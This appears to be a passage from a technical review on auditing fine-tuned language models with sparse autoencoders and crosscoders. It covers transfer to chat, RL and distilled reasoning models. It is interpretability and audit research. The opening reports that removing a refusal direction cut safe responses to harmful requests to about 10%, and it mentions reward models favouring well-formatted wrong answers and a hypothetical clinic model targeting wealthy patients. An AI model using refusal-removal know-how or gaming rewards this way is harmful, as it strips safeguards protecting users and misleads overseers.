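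The rebuilt direction still controlled the behaviour. When the team removed it from the chat model's activations at every layer, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing the true refusal direction had about the same effect. Adding the rebuilt direction made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests. The version built from the base model's most active latents was much weaker. Removing it left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it produced refusals less than 5% of the time.

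This is good evidence that latents from the base model take part in refusal after chat tuning, but their role is less clear. The team chose the 64 latents because they fire on harmful instructions, so removing them may stop the model from recognising harmful requests rather than remove its tendency to refuse. Either way, an auditor who judged these latents by how much of the direction they reproduce, which is a quarter, would have greatly underestimated their effect.

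### Where transfer is weaker

Results for other fine-tuned models are less encouraging. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) applied a base-model dictionary to the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B. The dictionary explained only 50% of the variance on the last token before the model began its answer. This figure isn't directly comparable with the *Feature Drift* averages, which cover all the tokens in a conversation, but it matters because the model commits to answering or refusing at that token.

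Although the dictionary missed half the variance, it contained a latent that strongly affected how the model began its answers. The latent fired on all 147 questions that the model refused to answer, and on about half of the 402 that it answered wrongly. Its direction promotes the word "As", the usual first word of the model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). Kazei added this direction at a single token on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. At a large enough strength, a refusal opening became the model's most likely first word in all 30 cases. Only about a third of such answers became full refusals, because the model can begin with "As of 2024" and still give an answer.

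Kazei also searched all 32,768 latents for one that marks confident wrong answers, and found only latents for topics, phrasing and formatting. The model may have no such concept, or the concept may be in the half of the variance the dictionary misses.

Transfer can also fail in a network's later layers. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied dictionaries for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to six reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to score answers. Reconstruction was good in the first ten of the 32 layers. In later layers, the error grew by orders of magnitude and the number of active latents became erratic. Sun and colleagues think these layers hold patterns specific to each reward model.

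Activations usually grow in later layers, which would increase the raw error even if transfer were perfect. That growth doesn't explain the erratic number of active latents, although a few tokens with very large activations might. Depth alone is an unlikely cause, because the *Feature Drift* dictionaries for the same Llama model transferred to its chat version at layers 11, 18 and 24. Training a model to produce scores instead of text may change its later layers more than chat tuning does.

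The first ten layers were still useful. The team found ten latents there that respond to formatting such as bold text and bullet points, and switched them off to stop the reward models favouring attractively formatted wrong answers. Accuracy on the hardest part of a standard benchmark rose by an average of 7.3 points.

A high error in a fine-tuned model also doesn't show that its task depends on new concepts. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to recognise AI-written text and built a simple classifier from the latents of the original model. They measured how often each detector gave a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. On familiar kinds of text, the fine-tuned model achieved 99.8% and the simple classifier 97.1%. On one unfamiliar test set, the fine-tuned model fell to 85.6% and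 the classifier to 94.2%. The base model evidently had most of the concepts that the task needs. The fine-tuned model might have learned others that raised its score on familiar text, but if so, they did not help on this test set.

### How a new concept can hide in a small error

It is tempting to infer from a low unexplained variance that fine-tuning has added no important concepts. Suppose it has added one, along a direction that the dictionary cannot reproduce at all. Let the concept be present on a small share $q$ of tokens, with strength $a$ when present, and let $V$ be the total variance per token. The unexplained variance then rises by about

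$$\Delta = \frac{q\,a^2}{V}$$

In Kazei's experiment, the push that changed the first word in all 30 cases was 0.46 times as long as a typical activation, which gives a realistic value for $a$. Suppose a fine-tuned model makes an equally strong push along a new direction once in every 500-token conversation. If $V$ is about the square of a typical activation's length, the rise is $0.46^2/500$, or about 0.04 percentage points. Switching from the base model to the chat model in the *Feature Drift* study added 2 or 3 points, as much as roughly 50 to 70 such concepts would add. A single one would be impossible to notice in the total, even if it determined how every answer began.

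Unexplained variance limits the number of large omissions. If 0.2 of the variance is unexplained, at most 500 perpendicular directions can each account for 0.0004 of the variance or more. Like the earlier limit on unseen classes above a given frequency, this one doesn't restrict the number below the threshold. The auditor also can't apply the limit to the rise in unexplained variance alone, because fine-tuning may reduce other errors, offsetting part of the error it adds.

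Explained variance may be a poor guide to how useful a dictionary is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares normal dictionaries with ones whose directions are random and stay fixed throughout training. The better of two random versions explained 43% of the variance, against 81% for a normal dictionary. But the random versions did only slightly worse in two other tests. When a single latent was used to detect a known concept, they were right about 70% of the time, against 77% for the normal dictionary. When latents were used to edit the model's behaviour, they scored 0.49, against 0.53 for the normal one. These tests may be too easy to separate good dictionaries from bad ones.

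Measuring the error at important tokens, such as the one before an answer, would help because a rare concept's effect would not be averaged with hundreds of other tokens. In the imagined example, the new direction would add about 21 percentage points to the unexplained variance at that token. The auditor would then know that something large was missing, but would need a method that can capture new directions, such as a crosscoder trained on both models, to identify it.

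### When a rotation repairs the error

A dictionary can also have a large error when there are no new concepts. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations, each trained from a different random starting point. A dictionary made for one copy failed on the others, with explained variance averaging below zero at every site from the middle of the network onwards.

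McCann then ran two copies on the same text and looked for the rotation that best lined up their activations. If the rows of $A_0$ and $A_N$ are the two models' activations on the same tokens, centred on their averages, the problem is to find

$$R = \arg\min_{O}\ \lVert A_N O - A_0\rVert_F$$

where $O$ can be any matrix that rotates or reflects the space without stretching it, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. There is a standard method for this, and one batch of text is enough. After the rotation, the original dictionary explained 85–99% of the variance in the other copies. The models had represented much the same information in different coordinates, and the old encoder had been looking for it in the wrong directions.

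Separately trained models can use different coordinates, but a fine-tuned model starts from its base model's, so large rotations should be less common after fine-tuning. Long training can still produce them. McCann applied a dictionary from step 3,000 of one Pythia model's training to the finished model at step 143,000. The explained variance was −0.86 before applying the rotation and 0.73 after, compared with 0.91 on the step-3,000 model. The gap of 0.18 may partly reflect concepts the model learned between those steps.

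A similar shift might explain part of the Gemma v1 failure in 2024, and an auditor could check this by fitting a rotation between the base and chat versions. Training the base dictionary further also worked for Mistral, and took less compute than training a new one. The 2024 researchers used 5 million tokens from the chat model, less than 1% of the text used for the original training. With the enormous activations included, the dictionary's explained variance rose from 32% to 65%, close to the 69% of a dictionary trained on the chat model from the start.

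However, a successful repair doesn't prove that the two models have the same concepts. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable angles, so it may line up a new concept with an unrelated old latent. Explained variance is a poor check on this. In a smaller model, McCann fed a dictionary random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the dictionary explained 94–98% of the variance, though the noise contained no concepts.

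The latents' firing patterns are a better check than explained variance, and the rotation restored them much less. McCann compared when each latent fired on the original Pythia model and on another copy reading the same text. The average correlation was close to zero before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. At the best layer, only about half of the latents had a correlation above 0.5. An auditor who relied on the old labels after such a repair would often misread the model, even if the dictionary explained nearly all of the variance.

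## What a base-model dictionary misses in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, and often check or abandon a step. Developers usually make them from base models, either by reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers or by distillation from a stronger model's written reasoning.

A base-model dictionary should miss fewer concepts after RL than after distillation. RL can only reward text that the model already produces at least occasionally, so the concepts behind that text are probably in the base model. Distillation trains the model to imitate text that the base model might never have written. Most of the evidence fits this expectation, but nobody has counted how many concepts a base-model dictionary misses after either kind of training.

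### A base dictionary after RL

The most direct test is a check that Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran in *SAEPO*, which uses a dictionary during RL to decide which words of a solution deserve credit for its success. They trained the dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on web text. It has 65,536 latents, and about eight fire on each token. To check that it still worked after 250 steps of RL, they fed the model the same maths and code solutions before and after that training. GRPO and GSPO are two RL algorithms.

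| Text | Algorithm | Cosine before RL | Cosine after RL | Top 1,000 latents retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | GRPO | 0.957 | 0.932 | 94.3% |
| Maths | GSPO | 0.957 | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code | GRPO | 0.952 | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| Code | GSPO | 0.952 | 0.949 | 97.1% |

The cosine compares each activation with its reconstruction. The last column shows what share of the 1,000 latents that fired most often before RL were still in the top 1,000 afterwards.

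That 97% overlap cannot reveal new concepts, however many there are, because a concept without a latent cannot appear on either list. The overlap also leaves out the other 64,536 latents, and a latent still counts as retained if it fires as often as before but on different words.

A missing direction would lower the cosine only slightly. One minus the squared cosine is the share of an activation's squared length that lies outside the direction of its reconstruction. On maths, this share rose from about 8.4% to between 11.6% and 13.1%. In the previous section, a new concept strong enough to change how an answer begins, and present once in 500 tokens, added about 0.04 percentage points to the error. Roughly 75 to 110 such concepts would produce the rise on maths, but slight shifts in the directions of old concepts could also account for all of it.

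This was also an easier test than an audit would be. The solutions came from the base model, so concepts that appear only in the trained model's own reasoning were less likely to show up. Both RL runs used the dictionary's latents to assign credit, which may have kept the model closer to the dictionary than ordinary RL would.

### A dictionary pooled over training

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) train one dictionary on activations pooled from the starting model and every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), then freeze it. They call this method Fixed-SAE Track. Unlike a dictionary trained only on the base model, a pooled one could in principle give a concept that emerges during RL its own latent, which would be inactive in the starting model and active in later checkpoints.

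For each latent $f$, they measure the change in average activation between the start and the final step $T$:

$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

A large $\Delta_f$ shows only that a latent became more active. It suggests a new concept only if the starting value $\bar{a}_f(0)$ is close to zero.

Pooling makes it possible to find new concepts, but it favours old ones. A latent's value is proportional to its concept's frequency and to its squared strength (see the previous section). If 13 checkpoints contribute equally and a concept exists only in the last, it is a thirteenth as frequent in the pool as in the final model. The dictionary may then omit it and include a concept that every checkpoint has.

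In their main experiment, Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 600 steps of RL on maths. The model was already chat-tuned, so the results concern what RL adds after that stage. The dictionary had 12,288 latents and covered layer 27 of 28. Only about ten latents changed substantially. Those that grew stronger respond to things like arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step, while those that weakened respond to the objects and units in a problem, or to connecting phrases. The largest change was more than four times as big at layer 27 as at layers 6 and 13.

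The dictionary was trained only on the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. It therefore couldn't learn a latent for a concept that appears halfway through a solution, such as noticing a mistake. The dictionary also left 52% of the variance unexplained in the starting model and 54% in the final one, so it could be missing many concepts.

#### What steering recovered

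To test whether the strengthened latents cause the improvement, Du and colleagues steered the starting model by adding the latents' directions to its activations. They scored each answer twice, once requiring the format that RL had rewarded and once accepting any format.

| Model | Correct, required format | Correct, any format | Used required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
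| Before RL, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, steering recovered around 80% of RL's gain. In these detailed results, steering recovered slightly more than the full gain, but most of that gain was in formatting. The starting model could already solve 27.5% of the problems but usually failed to present the answer as required. The confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 problems, so the any-format scores correspond to 33, 40 and 37 correct answers, too close to show a difference in reasoning.

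Reasoning was much harder to transfer. The team found a set of latents linked to arithmetic, and switching them off in the RL-trained model cut its any-format accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. Switching off a set of formatting latents made almost no difference. But holding the arithmetic latents at a high level in the starting model raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from RL. These latents stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the starting model. RL changed something that keeps them active, and the dictionary may have no latent for it.

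There is better evidence that the starting model could already do the reasoning. Du and colleagues identified 29 problems that a related model normally got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model before RL solved all 29 at least once, and about 24% of single attempts succeeded. RL had mainly made existing solutions more reliable. This may be less true of longer training, because another 2,000 steps raised any-format accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, and formatting can't explain that gain.

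A convincing test of the method would be to train a known new feature into a model and see whether the pooled dictionary finds it. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark for this purpose, with features known by construction, but report no results. The fraction of features the method misses is therefore unknown, so finding few new ones is only weak evidence that few exist.

### RL and distillation from the same base model

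A fair comparison of the two kinds of training needs the same base model and the same problems. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 maths problems. They trained one with RL, rewarding correct final answers, and the other with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model, which is a form of distillation. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B.

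They then trained a crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together. Each latent in a crosscoder has one activation, computed from all the models, but a separate decoder direction for each. If a latent contributes nothing to one model, training tends to shrink its direction there towards zero. The share of latent $k$ that belongs to the RL model is therefore

$$\text{share}_{\text{RL}} = \frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{RL}}\rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}}\rVert_1+\lVert d_k^{\text{SFT}}\rVert_1+\lVert d_k^{\text{RL}}\rVert_1}$$

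where $d_k$ is the latent's direction in each model and the double bars stand for the sum of absolute entries. A share near one third means that all three models use the latent about equally, and a share near 1 means that it is specific to the RL model.

Many latents were highly specific to the SFT model, and far fewer were highly specific to the RL model. Crosscoders trained on pairs of models showed the same contrast, including for a Llama model, and most of their latents were shared between the models. Shi and colleagues show these results as distributions without counts, so an auditor can't tell from them how many features are new.

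The contrast may partly reflect how much training changed each model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 50 times as high in the SFT runs as in the RL runs. The crosscoders also covered only the middle layer, whereas Du and colleagues found the largest RL changes near the output. Half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, another large reasoning model, and half was general text, so features that appear only in the RL model's own style of reasoning would have been rare. Crosscoders can also make shared features look specific to one model, which would inflate the counts for either kind of training.

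RL could have large effects on behaviour even if there were only a few RL-specific features. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces a whole learned behaviour, tool use, to one feature.

Shi and colleagues also looked for features behind RL's improvement on general knowledge questions. On questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, they found 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B that were consistently more active in the RL model. Switching these features off made the RL models lose between 14% and 46% of their correct answers to these questions, depending on the test. Amplifying them in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 56% of the wrong answers, which suggests that the base models could already use the features.

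Most of the gains from amplification are close to or below what random guessing would produce, although the 56% is well above it. On a four-option question that the base model got wrong, switching to another option at random would be right a third of the time. Amplifying random features by the same amount would show how much of the effect comes from just disturbing the model.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

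Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine pairs of base and reasoning models by trying to turn each base model into its reasoning version. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a very small dictionary on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its 5 to 15 latents become categories of reasoning, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
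2. Find the tokens where the base and reasoning models would write different next words. For each category, train a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's choice.
3. Let the base model solve new problems. Whenever the two models disagree about the next token, use the reasoning model's activation to choose a category, and add that category's vector to the base model.
4. Measure how much of the accuracy gap this hybrid closes:

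$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{reasoning-model accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

On three sets of maths problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for four models trained by RL, but only 11% for four distilled models. Recovery was essentially zero for the two smallest distilled models, roughly 15–20% for the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and about 20% for QwQ-32B, which was trained with SFT and then RL. The team concludes that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, and that distillation gives it new ones.

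The 76% recovery is strong evidence that the base models could carry out most of the reasoning steps. But the hybrid gets its timing from the reasoning model, which determines at every disagreement what kind of step comes next. If RL had added a concept such as "this approach isn't working", the hybrid would benefit from it even though the base model lacked it. High recovery therefore can't rule out new concepts that control timing, and an auditor might care about these more than about arithmetic.

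The result also does not test a base-model dictionary, because the category vectors come from training and can point in directions that the base model seldom uses and that its dictionary lacks.

Low recovery is harder to interpret because a distilled model may have new skills, as Venhoff and colleagues argue, or it may differ from its base in too many small ways for 15 vectors to reproduce. The RL and distilled models also came from different projects with different training data. If much of the RL gap was in formatting, as in Du and colleagues' experiment, a few vectors would easily close it.

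Results from another training method suggest that the source of the text matters as well as the presence of a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own solutions and a teacher model corrects it token by token. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained one crosscoder on the student before this training, the student after it, and the teacher. The crosscoder explained 75.5% of the variance in the original student and 76.0% in the trained one. It explained 75.6% and 75.9% in two versions of the student that had an extra warm-up stage and were not used to train the crosscoder. Because these figures are so similar, a large set of strong, frequent new directions is unlikely, but a few rare ones would not have changed the figures noticeably.

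### An old direction with a new effect

Distilled models can also reuse representations their base models already had. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often starting with "Wait". They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

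They had the distilled model write 300 reasoning traces and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. Then they ran the base model on the same text and computed a direction by subtraction:

$$v = \text{mean activation shortly before backtracking} - \text{mean activation overall}$$

The best activations came from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it backtrack much more often, and worked about as well as adding a direction computed from the distilled model. Adding either direction to the base model did not have this effect.

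Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation repurposed an existing direction. They checked that this direction doesn't directly promote words such as "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract. For instance, it might represent doubt in the base model without causing the model to change course.

This explains only part of the mechanism. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and $0.74^2$ is 0.55, so nearly half of the distilled model's direction (by squared length) is perpendicular to the base model's. That remainder could be new, or noise from averaging over a limited number of examples. The direction was also active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and sometimes inactive where it did. Ward and colleagues suspect that several signals trigger backtracking together. Their experiment could not have found a signal that exists only in the distilled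 model and is perpendicular to the direction they computed.

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, found directions that do appear to be new. They trained crosscoders with 32,768 latents on Qwen models and versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Most latents were shared, but some belonged almost entirely to the distilled models, including latents for self-correction and for verifying calculations. Strengthening one latent made a distilled model repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5-1?" The 14-billion-parameter model, the largest of the three, appeared to have more features of its own than the smaller ones.

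Baek and Tegmark also removed latents that fired on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", which made the distilled model much less likely to produce those words but hardly affected the base model. However, they removed only latents with a larger direction in the distilled model, so each removal subtracted more from that model's activations than from the base model's. Some difference would have appeared even if both models used the latents in the same way.

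These findings are compatible with Ward and colleagues' result. A distilled model could use a signal of doubt inherited from its base model to trigger a new response. Ward and colleagues may have detected the signal, since they looked several tokens before the backtracking, while Baek and Tegmark may have detected the response, since they selected latents by the words that mark it.

The evidence on distillation is mixed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also uses crosscoders, and concludes that SFT on reasoning traces repurposes shared features and suppresses some that only the base model uses, without creating new ones. Blocking training updates to the shared features eliminated the reasoning improvement, while blocking updates to the base-only features preserved it. This shows that the shared features were necessary for the improvement, but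 not that they were sufficient, since a new feature might depend on them.

### Latents that respond to wording

This evidence is less useful if a latent labelled "self-correction" only detects the word "wait". Researchers often find reasoning latents by comparing activations on reasoning text and ordinary text, but the two also differ in vocabulary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents found this way track reasoning or vocabulary, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 latents that best separated the two kinds of text.

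They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each latent into passages that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. For the rest, they had a language model write ordinary passages that would trigger the latent, and paraphrase reasoning passages so that the latent stopped firing but the meaning stayed the same. No latent they examined met all their criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

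Their theoretical explanation is that sparsity favours simple cues. Suppose a reasoning activation has two parts,

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector of average squared length 1, spread over $k-1$ other directions because the same reasoning can take many forms. If all the directions are perpendicular and the dictionary contains every one, the sparsity penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ reduces the size of each coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller coordinate to zero. The cue has one large coordinate and survives. The rest of the reasoning has many small coordinates, and most of them vanish. Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared length that survives from this second part is at most

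$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the dictionary keeps 64% of the cue's squared length. If the rest is spread over 100 directions, the dictionary keeps at most 5.4% of it, and if it is spread over 400, less than 0.01%. The paper proves a similar result for TopK dictionaries.

A dictionary can therefore miss most of a reasoning process even when it contains every direction involved. Neither a larger dictionary nor one trained on the reasoning model would solve this problem.

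The test may be too strict, because a model that reads "wait" in an ordinary passage might briefly prepare to reconsider something, and a latent that represents self-correction should then fire. The theorem also assumes that reasoning is spread over many directions, while Ward and colleagues found a single direction that strongly affects backtracking. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt any reasoning label based only on the passages where a latent fires, and they particularly affect Baek and Tegmark's word-based selection.

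Wording and reasoning may also be hard to separate within a model. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, trained a dictionary directly on a distilled Qwen model and suppressed the dictionary's three most active latents while the model reasoned. This damaged the layout of equations and final answers, and suppressing one of the three also made the model ramble and repeat itself. Du and colleagues switched off formatting latents in their small RL-trained model with almost no effect on accuracy, so how hard the two are to separate may depend on the model.

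### Repurposed or new

Part of the dispute comes from conflating whether the base model already had a direction with whether that direction already had the same effect. Backtracking in the distilled Llama model uses a direction that was already present in the base model, but its effect is new. An auditor needs to know both facts, because a label written for the base model may not describe the new effect.

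RL seems to repurpose existing directions more than it adds new ones. The base models could usually already solve the problems, and crosscoder studies found few features specific to RL. But the RL runs in these studies used small or medium-sized open models, mostly with rewards for correct maths, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a company trains a large model for months on many kinds of task. Distilled models probably do gain some new directions, since two crosscoder studies found them and the hybrids largely failed. Estimates of how many could still be too high, because changes in strength and crosscoder artefacts can both make an old feature look new.

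How a model was trained should therefore affect how an auditor uses a base-model dictionary. Suppose the chain of clinics had trained its model by RL, rewarding it for each follow-up appointment that patients booked. The model might have learned to use an existing concept of personal wealth to decide whom to invite back. The dictionary could already contain a latent for wealth, and the auditor could discover its new role by strengthening it and watching the recommendations change. If the model had instead learned from another company's model that already treated wealthy patients differently, it might have acquired a direction that the dictionary lacks. Retesting the old latents could then miss the behaviour.

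## Methods that find features outside the dictionary

To count the directions that a fixed dictionary lacks, an auditor needs a method that can record them. Comparing a fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's is simpler, but it can miss a change completely. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two methods of this kind on a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Using both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, both methods detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption, because it never showed in the answers.

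Four other methods compare the models' internals. Each trains a new dictionary on the fine-tuned model's activations, both models' activations together, the difference between the two models' activations, or the change in one part of the computation.

### A new SAE for the fine-tuned model

The most direct option is to train an ordinary SAE on the fine-tuned model's activations. A strong and frequent new direction should get its own latent. But the old directions get latents too, and the SAE does not indicate which latents are new.

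A test called latent scaling can help to separate them. It comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Take a latent with direction $d$, of length 1, and activation $f(x)$ on token $x$. Both models read the same text, and the test finds the multiple of the latent's output that best fits the activations $h_m(x)$ of each model $m$:

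$$\beta_m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\,d - h_m(x)\rVert_2^2 = \frac{\sum_x f(x)\,\big(d\cdot h_m(x)\big)}{\sum_x f(x)^2}$$

If the latent is either on or off, $\beta_m$ is proportional to the concept's average strength in model $m$ on the tokens where the latent fires. The ratio $\nu = \beta_{\text{base}}/\beta_{\text{tuned}}$ is close to 0 for a concept that only the fine-tuned model has and close to 1 for one that both models have equally.

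Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained an SAE on the middle layer of the Gemma 2 2B chat model and scored its latents this way. They found many chat-specific latents, most of them easy to interpret. They also tried scoring a base-model SAE on the chat model's activations, which would have avoided training a new dictionary, but the latents that looked chat-specific made no sense. They suspect that their base SAE may have been too small or undertrained, so this is only weak evidence against rescoring a fixed dictionary.

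A new SAE is poor at detecting feature drift. The latent described earlier fires on breaking news in the base model and also on medical emergencies after fine-tuning. If 80% of its firings in the fine-tuned model are still on news, the base model has the direction on 80% of the tokens where the latent fires, so $\nu$ is about 0.8 and the auditor will classify the latent as old.

A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee more useful latents. Dugan and colleagues trained new SAEs on their fine-tuned detector of AI-written text. On average, these had a lower error than the base-model SAEs and used far fewer latents at a time, but they were much worse at detecting AI text.

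### Crosscoders

Recall that a crosscoder gives each latent a single activation $f_j$ but a separate direction in each model, here $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{tuned}}$. To find the latents that belong to only one model, researchers often compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

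A value near 0.5 marks a shared latent, and a value above 0.9 marks one that looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

#### Shared features that look exclusive

The original crosscoder keeps its activations sparse by adding this penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\big)$$

Minder and colleagues show that this L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive in two ways.

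They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the base model, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. With squared errors, as in an ordinary SAE, the penalty lowers each strength by $\lambda/2$, or 0.4, so the concept keeps a strength of 0.6 in the fine-tuned model and disappears from the base reconstruction. The latent then has $\Delta_j = 1$, as a new concept would, instead of the 0.85 it would have without the penalty.

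The other is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only latent and a tuned-only latent that fire on the same tokens. Both versions give the same reconstruction. If the concept's activation is $\alpha$, a single shared latent has the penalty

$$\lambda\alpha\big(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\big)$$

and the pair has $\lambda\alpha\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lambda\alpha\lVert d^{\text{tuned}}\rVert$, which is the same amount. Training has no reason to prefer the shared latent, and each split adds one false new concept to an auditor's count.

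To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, which produced 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model. They then applied latent scaling separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error. Shrinkage leaves traces of the concept in the base model's error, and decoupling leaves them in the base model's reconstruction. Most of the 3,176 latents failed at least one of the two tests, so counting them all as new concepts would have greatly overstated the number.

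#### Training with BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues address this by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, an average of $k$ per token. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the lengths of the decoder directions, so shrinkage mostly disappears. It also discourages decoupling, because a concept split across two latents uses two of the limited activations where a shared latent would use one. Nearly all the latents that looked exclusive in the new crosscoder passed both tests. They included one for false statements by the user, one for personal questions to the model and several for different kinds of refusal. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* uses BatchTopK for the same reason.

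BatchTopK is also biased, towards shared latents. A latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error by 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over one that lowers the error by 1.0 in the fine-tuned model alone. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, more latents looked exclusive, but decoupling also increased, and no more of them passed the tests.

Even a correctly trained crosscoder will count some drifted features as new. In the breaking-news example, the ideal solution under BatchTopK is a shared latent for the news stories and an exclusive latent for the emergencies, both with the same direction. Minder and colleagues list this as a major limitation because the method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one with a new firing pattern.

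The crosscoder also misses much of what changed between the base and chat models. To measure this, the team added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and checked how much closer this brought the next-token predictions to the chat model's own. Using every latent closed 59% of the gap, but adding the crosscoder's reconstruction error instead closed slightly more. On the first few tokens of an answer, the latents closed 78% of the gap, and the error closed less than half as much.

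#### Reserving latents for one model

Dedicated feature crosscoders counter the bias towards shared latents by dividing the dictionary in advance into latents exclusive to model A, latents exclusive to model B, and shared latents. The decoder rebuilds each model's activations from only that model's own latents and the shared ones, so an exclusive latent's decoder vector for the other model is exactly zero.

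Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested the design on artificial data containing 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one of the two models. The design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably true for real models. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so stopping training early would miss the exclusive concepts first.

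Reserving latents generally produced more false positives. Some reserved latents held shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false positives worth accepting in safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. False positives are a bigger problem for counting, which needs few errors of either kind. The auditor also chooses how many latents to reserve, so reserving 5% of a dictionary of 131,072 latents gives about 6,550 exclusive ones whether fine-tuning added ten concepts or ten thousand.

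#### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a model one false fact, is a hard case for crosscoders because the change contributes so little to the total error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

$$L_\Delta = \big\lVert (h_{\text{tuned}}-h_{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta \big\rVert_2^2$$

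The matrices $W$ hold the decoder directions. The vector $z_\Delta$ contains only the activations of the non-shared latents, which make up 80% of the dictionary, so shared latents can't account for the difference. The training text includes each model's answers to ordinary prompts, and both models process all of them, which reveals changes that general web text might not.

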